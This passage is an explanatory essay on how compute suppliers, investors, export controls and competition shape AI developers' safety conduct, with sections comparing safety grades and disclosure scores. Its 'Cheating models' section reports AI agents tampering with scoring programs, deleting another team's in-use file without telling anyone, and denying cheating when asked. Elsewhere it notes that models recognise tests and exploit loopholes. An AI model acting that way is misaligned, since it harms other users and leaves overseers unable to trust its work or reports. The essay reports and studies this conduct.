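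p = BXₚ^β and s = AXₛ^α/p^θ.

A and B are constants, while β and α measure how fast performance and safety improve with more computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

If cheaper chips lead identical developers to double both kinds of computing, each developer's odds of not causing a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are 0.5 and θ is 2, the odds fall by 29 percent, so a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster drops to 86 percent. If θ is 0.5 instead, the chance rises to about 91 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that higher chip prices make identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

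Nvidia's market power raises the price of computing. The higher price makes AI safer if θ is high, even if Nvidia only pursues profit, and more dangerous if θ is low. Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger, but how a chatbot behaves in conversation is weak evidence about the risk of disasters.

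A supplier can also charge its customers different prices. In the model, a large enough discount for one developer nearly eliminates the risk of disaster, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can spend its cheap computing on safety. Smaller discounts are less reliable. Favouring a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often increases the risk, because the rival cuts back on safety to keep up. These results come from solving the model at many chosen values, not from a proof, and they assume that no firm can enter or leave the race.

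Jensen and colleagues suggest that researchers study contracts that offer cheap computing in return for a promised level of safety. No supplier is known to have offered one. Cloud companies give some developers discounts, but they choose those developers for commercial reasons.

### Investments and exclusive supply

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which includes these publicly reported sums.

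| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returns to the investor as payment for computing. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it risked little, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The investors also receive a share of revenue and, in some cases, access to the developer's technology. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

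An investor with this much at stake could insist on longer testing and has some reason to, since a disaster could wipe out its investment. But it would also lose money if its partner fell behind. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. All three cloud companies also develop AI models, so an investor that asks its partner to slow down may be helping its own products.

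An investor has more power over a developer when it is also the developer's only supplier. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 and built a supercomputer for it alone. In late 2023, some developers without such a partner waited months to rent AI chips. FTC staff warned that a cloud company might limit what it sells to its partner's rivals, which would slow those rivals down regardless of how carefully they tested.

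Anthropic has since spread its purchases across more suppliers. It plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, with SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its suppliers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. A developer with several suppliers can more easily refuse a demand from one of them.

Nvidia has been buying companies that other developers rely on. In September it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open-weight models. The Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia also signed a licensing deal with the chip company Groq and hired its founder, and the department is examining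 whether Nvidia designed that deal to avoid antitrust review (Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*).

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes similar scrutiny in Europe, where the EU's top court is due to rule this month on the review of Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai. The FTC is also reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm. All of these inquiries concern competition. If they weaken the suppliers, developers will find it easier to switch, including to a supplier that asks fewer questions about safety.

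As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia could refuse to host a dangerous model, which would affect developers who are not bound by a cloud contract. But Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, and it sells more chips when more people run freely available models.

### Contract terms

Cloud companies already use contracts to influence when developers release models. FTC staff describe at least one partnership in which the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. That term protected the cloud company's sales, but the same contract could have required a month of safety tests before release. None of the main types of contract terms in the FTC report makes access to computing conditional on safety, although the published version blacks out many details.

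Microsoft has come closer with the models from other developers that it resells to businesses through its Azure cloud. In August 2025, it was preparing to add xAI's Grok 4. After testers who had tried to make the model misbehave reported "ugly" results, Microsoft limited it to a private preview for selected customers, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025). Microsoft offered the model more widely after a month of work with xAI that included safety tests, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*.

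Microsoft was less strict with a later version, Grok 4.20. It sold the model even though its own evaluation found it "less safe than other models" that Microsoft sells in the same way, with a higher risk of hateful, sexual and violent content. Microsoft reported this finding in the model's catalogue entry, *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to be careful about selling Grok, because a bank will complain to Microsoft if a chatbot it bought there insults the bank's customers. But Microsoft controlled only Grok's access to Azure customers. xAI had its own computing capacity and could sell Grok directly, so Microsoft could delay some sales but could not keep Grok off the market.

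### How much a supplier gains from safety

Suppliers have more reason to pay for safety if their customers will pay more for a safer product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much of the gain from a safer product a supplier can keep. In the paper, the supplier is an AI developer, and its customers are competing businesses that use its model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost and the developer pays nothing directly.

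The developer first chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains separately with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own before they compete for customers as Cournot assumed, by choosing how much to sell. In a simple version of the model, an agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + √n),

where n is the developer's safety data, k is the agency's own, and b sets the size of accident costs. The square root reflects the fact that the developer's general data is less useful for an agency's particular task.

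A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but the agencies as a group gain nothing when a customer moves from one to another. Each agency's incentive to invest therefore exceeds the level that would maximize the industry's profit by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

where m is the number of agencies and γ runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. With four agencies and γ = 0.8, the factor is 3. Because each extra piece of data helps less than the last, the agencies aim for about 1.7 times as much safety data as would be most profitable for them together.

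Adding competitors can still reduce each agency's incentive to invest in safety. At γ = 0.8, going from two agencies to four reduces it by 27 percent, because each agency sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent. The agencies over-invest only compared with what they would choose if they coordinated.

The developer, by contrast, may skip safety training that would save the agencies more than it costs. Suppose $1 million of the developer's training would save each of the four agencies $400,000 on its own training, or $1.6 million in total. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat fee, the developer collects half the savings, or $800,000, so it skips the training. If it charges for each word fragment the model processes, it collects only about $590,000, because such a fee also raises the agencies' costs per sale. The four agencies would gain by jointly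 paying for the training, but each negotiates alone.

A developer with more bargaining power keeps more of the savings and so invests more, which is a real argument that concentration among suppliers can improve safety. But the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because agencies that do some safety training themselves make up for whatever the developer leaves out. Users are then equally safe, but at a higher cost. A developer that serves enough agencies may do so much safety training that the agencies add none.

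Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency, or a cloud company that shares in a developer's revenue, has much less reason to pay to prevent catastrophes than to fix faults that drive customers away, because most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to these companies.

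### Refusing to supply

A cloud company can cut off a developer's computing power, but a chipmaker can usually only withhold the next delivery, since the chips it has already sold keep working. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has come closest to threatening a shutdown for safety reasons. In May 2026 it leased Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk had spent time with senior Anthropic staff beforehand and said he was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity.

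Musk then wrote, in posts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that SpaceX would supply AI companies "taking the right steps" and reserved the right to take back the computing power if their AI harmed humanity. According to *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), this condition was not in the press release, and it is unclear whether it is in the contract.

Even if the contract lets SpaceX take back the computing when Claude does harm, SpaceX would be a poor judge of that harm. It competes with Anthropic, so it could benefit from taking the computing back even if Claude had done nothing harmful. Microsoft also found SpaceX's own model, Grok 4.20, less safe than others. Later in May, Musk gave a purely commercial reason for wanting a short lease, writing that "if compute gets super tight" SpaceX might need it back (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic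 Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

The two companies have since become more dependent on each other. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the computing, which SpaceX expects to do in December, and the contracts allow Anthropic to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029. These figures come from 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's share prospectus. SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

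A supplier that depends on a customer for so much of its revenue will usually hesitate to cut it off. A shortage of computing changes this, because other buyers would quickly take the capacity. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would happily take the chips back. The shortage also makes a cutoff more damaging to the developer. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth in early 2026 but was growing at an eightyfold annual rate. It had to limit how much customers could use Claude.

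The ordinary exit terms are also too slow for an emergency. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that neither company can give notice before January 2027, and the notice period is 90 days. An AI system attacking other companies' computers could do a great deal of damage in that time.

### Governments acting through suppliers

A single supplier that turns customers away for safety reasons may lose them to a competitor. A government can avoid this problem by binding all suppliers at once. In November 2026 the US government did so to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres.

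The US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, and the Colossus 1 data centre has nearly 300 times as many chips.

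The rule treats linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on.

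Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify who uses their chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). A January 2026 rule, set out in a Federal Register notice, had already made some chip buyers screen their remote users. Cloud companies and data-centre operators therefore do much of the government's checking, although they would earn more by serving everyone.

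Concentration makes this kind of control possible. Data centres around the world need chips from a few American designers, and officials can watch those designers more easily than they can watch every data centre. The control could weaken if it pushed foreign customers towards other chipmakers.

The rule's purpose is national security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it to stop companies from getting around existing limits on sensitive technology. The rule applies to Chinese developers regardless of how careful they are, and it doesn't restrict American developers that skip their tests.

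Restricting one group of developers may even reduce safety. It resembles giving their rivals a discount, and in the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer that falls somewhat behind may cut corners to catch up. A large enough gap could instead let the leaders spend more on safety. Which effect is stronger depends partly on θ, whose value nobody knows.

A government could use the same mechanism for safety by requiring data centres to ask their largest customers for test results. That would give it a way to enforce a pause without relying on developers to police one another. The requirement would miss some dangerous systems if developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, as Anthropic says it has. So far, the American government has used suppliers' leverage far more forcefully than the suppliers have, but it has done so to control who gets computing power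 rather than how safely they use it.

### When many users depend on one supplier

Concentration creates another risk even if every company behaves carefully. When many users rely on one model, one cloud company or one chip factory, a single failure affects all of them.

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to help diagnose patients, and any given model has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a year. If all ten use the same model, there is a 1 percent chance that they are all affected at once. If each uses a different model and the failures are independent, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least one hospital is affected, but practically no chance that all ten are. In both cases, an average of one hospital is affected every ten years. But a hospital can send its patients to the others only if those hospitals are still working normally, so a failure at all ten would do more harm than separate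 failures in different years.

A widely used AI model may fail less often. In Tsoy's analysis, a developer gains more from safety training when it serves more businesses, because one improvement helps them all. If the extra training halved the chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the average number of affected hospitals would also halve. But all ten hospitals would still be far more likely to be affected at once than if they used independent models.

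Counting brands can overstate their independence. Ten developers may rent from the same cloud company. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google, so an earthquake at its factories would hurt customers of both. Similar training methods could also give different models the same flaw. Having four suppliers protects Anthropic if one cloud company has an outage, but a flaw in Claude would reach users on all four.

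Dependence also makes a safety shutdown harder to carry out, because suppliers and governments will be more reluctant to switch off a model as more people use it. If hospitals rely on a model, for example, cutting off its developer also takes the model away from their patients.

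## Why developers in the same market behave differently on safety

Market structure can't fully determine how developers behave on safety, because frontier developers with the same suppliers, rivals and customers differ widely. In July 2026, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic a C+ for safety and xAI an F. How much structure does determine is harder to say, because a pressure that all developers share can be strong without making them alike. Economists had the same difficulty when they tried to work out how much of a firm's profit comes from its industry.

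### Profits: the industry or the firm

In 1985 Schmalensee analysed accounts the FTC had collected from large American manufacturers, broken down by line of business. A business's industry explained about 20 percent of the variation in profit rates. Its market share explained less than 1 percent, and its parent corporation made no measurable difference. The results favoured Bain's focus on industries over Demsetz's focus on efficient firms, but left about 80 percent of the variation unexplained.

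Schmalensee had figures for only one year, so he couldn't tell a business that was always profitable from one that had been lucky. Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, used four years of the same data and separated lasting differences from temporary ones. In his approach, a business's profit rate is a sum:

overall average + year + industry + corporate parent + the business itself + chance.

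If the average return is 10 percent, a business in a good industry (+2), with a capable parent company (+1), excellent products (+5) and a factory fire that year (−3) would earn 15 percent. With data on enough businesses over enough years, a researcher can estimate how much each of these effects varies. Rumelt attributed about 8 percent of the variation in returns to lasting differences between industries and about 46 percent to lasting differences between businesses in the same industry. Another 8 percent or so came from industries having good or bad years, an effect that Schmalensee's data could not separate from lasting differences between industries.

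*How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* (McGahan and Porter, 1997) looked beyond manufacturing and attributed 19 percent of the variation in profits to the industry, more than Rumelt had, and 32 percent to the business. Industry mattered less in manufacturing than in services, retail and transport, so Rumelt's sample of manufacturers may partly explain his lower estimate. *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?* (Vanneste, 2017) pooled 18 samples from 16 studies. The table shows the percentage of the variation in profits attributed to each factor.

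| Study | Industry | Corporate parent | Individual business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmalensee (1985) | 20 | 0 | Not separated from chance |
| Rumelt | 8 | Under 2 | 46 |
| McGahan and Porter | 19 | 4 | 32 |
| Vanneste | 8 | 14 | 36 |

The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Vanneste simulated an economy in which industry and business mattered equally, then applied a measure that many earlier studies had used. With two businesses in each industry, industry appeared to account for 51 percent of the variation and business for 19 percent. With 167 businesses in each, industry appeared to account for 33 percent and business for 38 percent. Even with better measures, comparing variances exaggerates the gap between large and small effects, because variances are squared quantities. Business matters more than four times as much as industry when Vanneste compares variances, but only about twice as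 much when he takes their square roots.

A more serious problem for AI is that all these figures describe differences in profits. Bowman and Helfat (2001), in *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?*, point out that a factor that affects every firm's profits equally explains none of the variation. They also caution that a large business effect doesn't prove that strategy matters, since some of it reflects a firm's history and habits, which managers cannot easily change.

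Suppose four developers would test their models for 40, 30, 20 and 10 days if they had no rivals, and competition halves these figures to 20, 15, 10 and 5. The most careful developer still tests for four times as long as the least careful, and a researcher comparing only these four would attribute all of the variation to the firms and miss the effect of competition. Differences between developers in the same market can refute the claim that market structure determines their conduct, but measuring how much competition affects that conduct requires comparing them over time or with developers in another market.

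### How outsiders grade the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the treatment of whistleblowers and the military use of AI. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

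Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, with 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33, so poor grades were not confined to one country. In the half-year since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both faced much the same rivals throughout.

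The companies differed least on how they plan to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. None scored above a D+, and six of the nine got an F. Customers can't observe this work and would rarely pay for it, so the low grades fit the evidence from other industries that competition rewards visible quality. But nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, so even a developer under no commercial pressure might have scored badly.

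Graders working from public documents cannot easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. The institute acknowledges this, and adds that it must assume official reports are truthful. It also gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began. Part of xAI's fall may therefore reflect less disclosure rather than worse safety work, although Microsoft's own tests of Grok 4.20 also give reason for concern.

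*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies only on disclosure, using 100 indicators that cover matters such as training data, computing, risks and the effects of their products. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), by members of the same team, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

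Wan and colleagues' data partly support the view that the market determines how much developers disclose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI, and all five landed in the exact middle of the disclosure ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies share an incentive to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Much of the overall spread in scores comes from including companies such as IBM and Midjourney, which hardly compete with each other. Among the largest direct rivals, the market seems to determine disclosure much more, though xAI is a clear exception.

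Transparency is also only loosely related to safety. A company could publish its energy use and the sources of its training data and still release a dangerous model. The scores also depend on the effort a company puts into reporting, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to search for information.

### Cheating models

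Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers how models behave, rather than what companies do. Gray Swan gave AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. Cheating could mean tampering with the program that scored the agent's work or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone.

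OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent. A ranking based on one model per company could therefore put Google third or last, depending on which Google model was chosen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent.

| Developer | Safety grade, 2026 | Transparency group, 2025 | Cheating rates, 2026 |
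|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Middle | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Middle | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google | 2.01 | Middle | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | Bottom | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The small differences in cheating rates may be due to chance. Gray Swan's margin of error puts the rate for Opus 5.5 between 1.2 and 7.8 percent, and the top of that range nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with some of the companies it ranks.

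A model's behaviour is also an imperfect measure of its maker's effort. Google sells its Flash models as fast, cheap alternatives to its larger ones, and a cheap model may cheat more even if the company's safety researchers work equally hard on both. Companies may also focus on different problems. Google's newest models were among the best Gray Swan tested at resisting attacks that hide instructions in a web page or document an agent reads. OpenAI had a particular reason to work on cheating after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its models' low rate of cheating four months later could mean that the company learned from that embarrassing accident, but Gray Swan's results don't show why the rate is low.

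Some failures appear across the whole industry. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Rivalry might explain this if every company had rushed, but so might a shared training method. Most developers now rely on reinforcement learning, which can strengthen both good reasoning and tricks that fool the scorer. A monopolist using the same method would have the same problem.

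### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the risks of more capable models, give more direct evidence of shared pressure. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. The company reasoned that if a rival already posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic would add little to that risk.

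That reasoning holds only if the developers share one risk, as in Polborn's model, rather than running separate ones. If a rival's careless release has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, an equally careless second release adds nothing to a shared risk, but it nearly doubles the total, to 9.75 percent, if the risks are independent. In the independent case, a developer that relaxes its rules causes that increase itself, even if it blames its rival.

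Developers had retreated further by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some made the promise depend on what competitors did. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a durable replacement.

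These four companies have different owners, founders and customers, so a cause specific to one company can't explain why all four moved in the same direction. Competition is the obvious explanation, and the companies that mention rivals more or less say so, but a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has good reason to blame its competitors. Another possible cause is that the models had become more capable. A promise to stop at some level of danger is easy to keep while that level is far off, and developers might have reconsidered theirs as they approached it even with fewer rivals.

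Developers have also moved together towards more caution. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies were competing fiercely, but their shared technology gave them the same problem and they responded in similar ways.

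### Shorter tests and a new rival

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check a new model for dangers. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both explanations could be true. But one GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, which is a reason to doubt that a few days are enough.

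Time is also an imperfect measure of care. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release have become harder to rely on, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes. A developer would therefore have to improve its tests just to learn as much about a model as before. Automating the tests may save time without solving this problem.

Competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek seems to have had little effect on when OpenAI released its next model. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best on difficult reasoning. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on January 31, but Altman had already announced on January 17 that it would come out in about two weeks.

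The researchers published one edition of the transparency index before DeepSeek's entry, in May 2024, and the next after it, in December 2025. Wan and colleagues list the change in score for six companies, and all six scored lower the second time. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lost about 7 points on average, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral had built their reputations on open-weight models, so DeepSeek arguably threatened their position the most.

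This pattern is suggestive, but it falls well short of a proper before-and-after study because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators between the two editions, and the new ones may have suited some companies better. IBM, which also publishes open-weight models, achieved the highest score in the index's history in 2025. DeepSeek's effect on American developers is also hard to study because it released R1 on the day Donald Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. A researcher who found less testing after January 2025 would have to separate the effect of a new competitor from that of a new government.

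### Costly moves made alone

A developer that gives something up before its rivals do shows that competition leaves it some room to choose. In a September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In the sequel, on November 30, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

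The six-week delay may do little for safety. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods than it would have had in November.

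The 14-day wait should matter more if Anthropic maintains it. In the same model, keeping the wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. All these estimates depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland stresses that the comparable estimates for a longer wait are highly uncertain.

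The delay may have been costly for Anthropic even if it had little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, because customers who need a better model in March may buy it elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell how much business Anthropic stands to lose, and it may win some back if better research makes its next model stronger. The pause on releases is probably the more expensive step, because it holds back products Anthropic could otherwise sell.

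Anthropic had the top-ranked model in November, which may also have made restraint easier. A leader that knows it is well ahead can take more precautions than a developer in a close race, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. A market can therefore give different firms different incentives, and a good theory of market structure would predict some of the variation in their conduct. However, leading isn't enough to make a developer careful. xAI was briefly a plausible leader in 2025 and still received a D in the winter edition of the safety index.

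Moonshot was trying to catch up with the leaders when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Because anyone can download Moonshot's models and remove their tendency to refuse requests, leaving out dangerous knowledge is one of the few safeguards that might last. It also makes the models less useful to legitimate customers who defend computer systems, because they need many of the same skills as attackers.

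Moonshot gave up less than 10 points, and the finished model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent. One careful decision is also weak evidence of how a developer treats other risks. Open-weight models from Moonshot, Nvidia and Z.ai were among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

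### Owners, founders, customers and skill

Ownership is one possible explanation for these differences. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. It got the best governance grade in the safety index, a B, while xAI got an F. But xAI also began as a public benefit corporation and later gave up that status, so the form lasts only as long as the owners are committed to it. The index also cannot show that ownership leads to better safety work, because company structure is one of its 37 indicators. A developer with the right legal form scores higher even if it tests no more than its rivals.

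Developers whose founders dismiss the dangers of advanced AI seem to do less about safety, but a founder's concern does not seem to predict careful conduct. Mistral's leaders have tended to play down these dangers, and the company came last. Elon Musk has warned about them for more than a decade and signed the 2023 call for a pause, yet the graders found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The institute's report also describes a gap between reassuring words and commercial conduct at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Founders who dismiss a risk are unlikely to spend money on reducing it, but those who fear it may decide that the best protection is to build the technology first.

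Differences in customers may explain more, at least for disclosure. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies in the 2025 index, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that wants to use a model must answer to its own regulators and lawyers, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from, which people using a free chat app rarely do. If customers are the reason, the differences in disclosure are weaker evidence against the influence of market structure than they seem, because these developers are not really selling in the same market. But customer type can't explain the gap between xAI and OpenAI, since both sell to consumers and businesses.

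Skill and money matter too. A developer may want a model that never cheats but not know how to train one. Anthropic reduced its cheating rate from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between two versions of Opus, which seems more likely to reflect better methods than different values. Smaller companies also have fewer people for tests, paperwork and surveys. But a lack of resources is a poor excuse for xAI, whose owner has enough computing power to rent some to Anthropic.

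Nine companies are too few to separate these influences. Anthropic has an unusual legal form, founders worried about safety, many business customers and strong technical skill, and any of these could account for its grade. Rumelt found that businesses differ but could not identify why, even with thousands of observations.

### The race to the top

Competition might sometimes make developers more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push the others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar but less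 regular effect among customers and the media.

Suppose a safety practice costs each of four developers $50 million a year. A developer loses researchers worth $90 million to its rivals if it alone lacks the practice, and gains the same amount if it alone has it. Each developer does better by adopting the practice whatever the others do. Once all four have adopted it, none has a recruiting advantage, but none can drop it without losing staff. The incentives have the same structure as in a race to the bottom, except that competition pushes developers to adopt the safety practice rather than abandon it.

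No developer adopts the practice if it also slows releases and loses each of them another $60 million in sales to faster rivals, because the total cost of $110 million then exceeds the $90 million at stake in recruitment. A race to the top should therefore spread practices that are visible and fairly cheap, but not those that take a lot of time.

The record of the past three years broadly fits this prediction. Anthropic published the first major safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind the next spring. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. The leading developers have since weakened only their promises to pause, which would cost the most to keep. Besides recruitment, the frameworks also spread because governments pressed companies for such commitments, notably at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

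Researchers looking for a job are better judges of safety than most customers. They understand the technology, know people inside the companies, and will see after joining whether a company keeps its promises. They are also scarce, so developers have reason to heed their preferences. Competition for researchers is therefore a more plausible reason for developers to be careful than competition for customers, at least when the harm would fall on third parties. It works only while enough talented people prefer a careful employer to a richer or faster one. Amodei's evidence that they do is his own experience at a company that attracts such people, and he doesn't count how many practices spread or how many rivals ignored.

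A leading company has the most influence over its rivals' practices, but Amodei also concedes that it must keep improving its models to stay in the lead, which speeds up the whole field. The argument for leading is also convenient for a company that wants to win. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He says its example would still have some influence if it were not in the lead, so the argument does not require Anthropic to be first whatever the consequences.

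## How safety rules and safety claims change who can compete

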